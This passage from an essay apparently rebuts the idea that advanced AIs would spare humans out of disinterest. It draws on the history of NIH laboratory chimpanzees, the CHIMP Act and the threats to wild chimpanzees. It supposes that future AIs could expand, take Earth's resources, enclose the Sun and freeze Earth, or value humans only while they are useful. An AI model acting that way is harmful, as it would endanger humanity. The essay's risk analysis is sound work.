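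His own forecast makes it hard to believe that this protection would last. Right after he describes protection through lack of interest on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that AIs need matter and energy, and that he can't conceive of them not expanding until they fill the visible universe. He expects trillions of types of AI, competing for every kind of niche. If one type in a billion had a use for the Earth, each trillion types would include a thousand that did. Any of those could take what it needed unless others stopped it. The AI historians might try, but they would need enough power to hold off all the others.

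AIs could do harm without coming to Earth. If they surrounded the Sun with solar panels and left no gap, Earth would freeze.

### What protected the chimpanzees?

Musk prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees, which people could wipe out but haven't. Chimpanzees are a better test than ants because people find them fascinating and have studied them for a century. The United States also stopped using them for invasive research within the last fifteen years, so we can look at why.

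Human interest harmed the chimpanzees kept in laboratories. In 1986 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, started breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research. But chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely became ill, so they were a poor model of the disease. NIH stopped the breeding in 1995 and was left with hundreds of long-lived animals that it had little use for.

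Scientists had lost interest in chimpanzees that still cost money to keep, which is close to the situation Schmidhuber predicts for humans. Laboratories usually kill mice at that point. But in 1997 a National Research Council committee advised against killing surplus chimpanzees to control their numbers, largely because they are so similar to people. In 2000, Congress passed the CHIMP Act, which set up a national sanctuary system. The government pays about three quarters of the cost of their care, and the sanctuary has to raise the rest.

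The research itself went on until a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed it in 2011. NIH had asked whether chimpanzees were scientifically necessary, and the committee concluded that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees didn't need them. Other methods had become good enough, including genetically modified mice and tests on cells. The committee said a few uses might still be justified, and couldn't agree on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees.

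The committee also insisted that it couldn't separate necessity from ethics. It pointed out that the chimpanzee's closeness to humans makes it especially useful for research but also calls for a stronger justification. It proposed that researchers use chimpanzees only if the work was necessary for public health, no other method would do, and the animals lived in suitable surroundings. NIH accepted the recommendations the same day.

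In 2013 NIH decided to retire most of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve, another example of option value. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, as wild ones already were. Anyone who wanted to do harmful experiments on them then needed a permit and had to show that the work would help the species. That November, NIH gave up its reserve. Its director, Francis Collins, said NIH had received only one application to use the animals since 2013, and the applicants had withdrawn it.

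So scientific interest didn't protect these chimpanzees. The loss of that interest helped by making the research easy to give up, but by itself it would have left the animals in cages or led to their deaths. Moral concern kept people from treating them like surplus mice, and the law turned that concern into permits and a budget. The law still mattered years later. NIH decided in 2019 that several dozen chimpanzees in New Mexico were too frail to move to the sanctuary, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that keeping them there broke the CHIMP Act.

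It is less clear how much the moral concern would have achieved if chimpanzees had still been useful. The committee's rules allowed necessary research to continue, and American laboratories used nearly 70,000 monkeys and other primates in 2019. Monkeys suffer too, but researchers still think they need them. People stopped experimenting on chimpanzees when research would lose little by it. An AI with similar values might be considerate to humans once it had no use for them, and much less considerate before that.

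Interest may have helped protect chimpanzees indirectly. Jane Goodall went to Tanzania in 1960 to study them in the wild, and her reports of their toolmaking and family lives changed how the public saw them. Her institute was later among the groups that petitioned the government to protect captive chimpanzees. Her findings led many people to care about chimpanzees because those people already cared about creatures with families and feelings. An AI that didn't care about such creatures could read everything Goodall wrote and feel no obligation to them.

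Chimpanzees are much worse off outside the laboratories. The species is endangered, and estimates of the wild population range from about 170,000 to 300,000. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the number of western chimpanzees, one of four subspecies, fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014. Hunters kill chimpanzees for meat, farmers and companies clear their forests, and human diseases spread to them. Most of the people responsible have nothing against chimpanzees, and few of the people who find chimpanzees fascinating live nearby.

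Scientific interest has directly protected wild chimpanzees in Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, where scientists have watched them since 1979. Geneviève Campbell and colleagues (2011) found many more monkeys, chimpanzees and small antelopes inside the research area than in the forest around it, probably because poachers avoid the scientists. Sophie Köndgen and colleagues (2008) traced several deadly outbreaks among the Taï chimpanzees to common human respiratory viruses brought by the scientists. They still judged that the chimpanzees were better off with the researchers there, because poachers killed more of them than the viruses did. This protection would end if funding for the research stopped.
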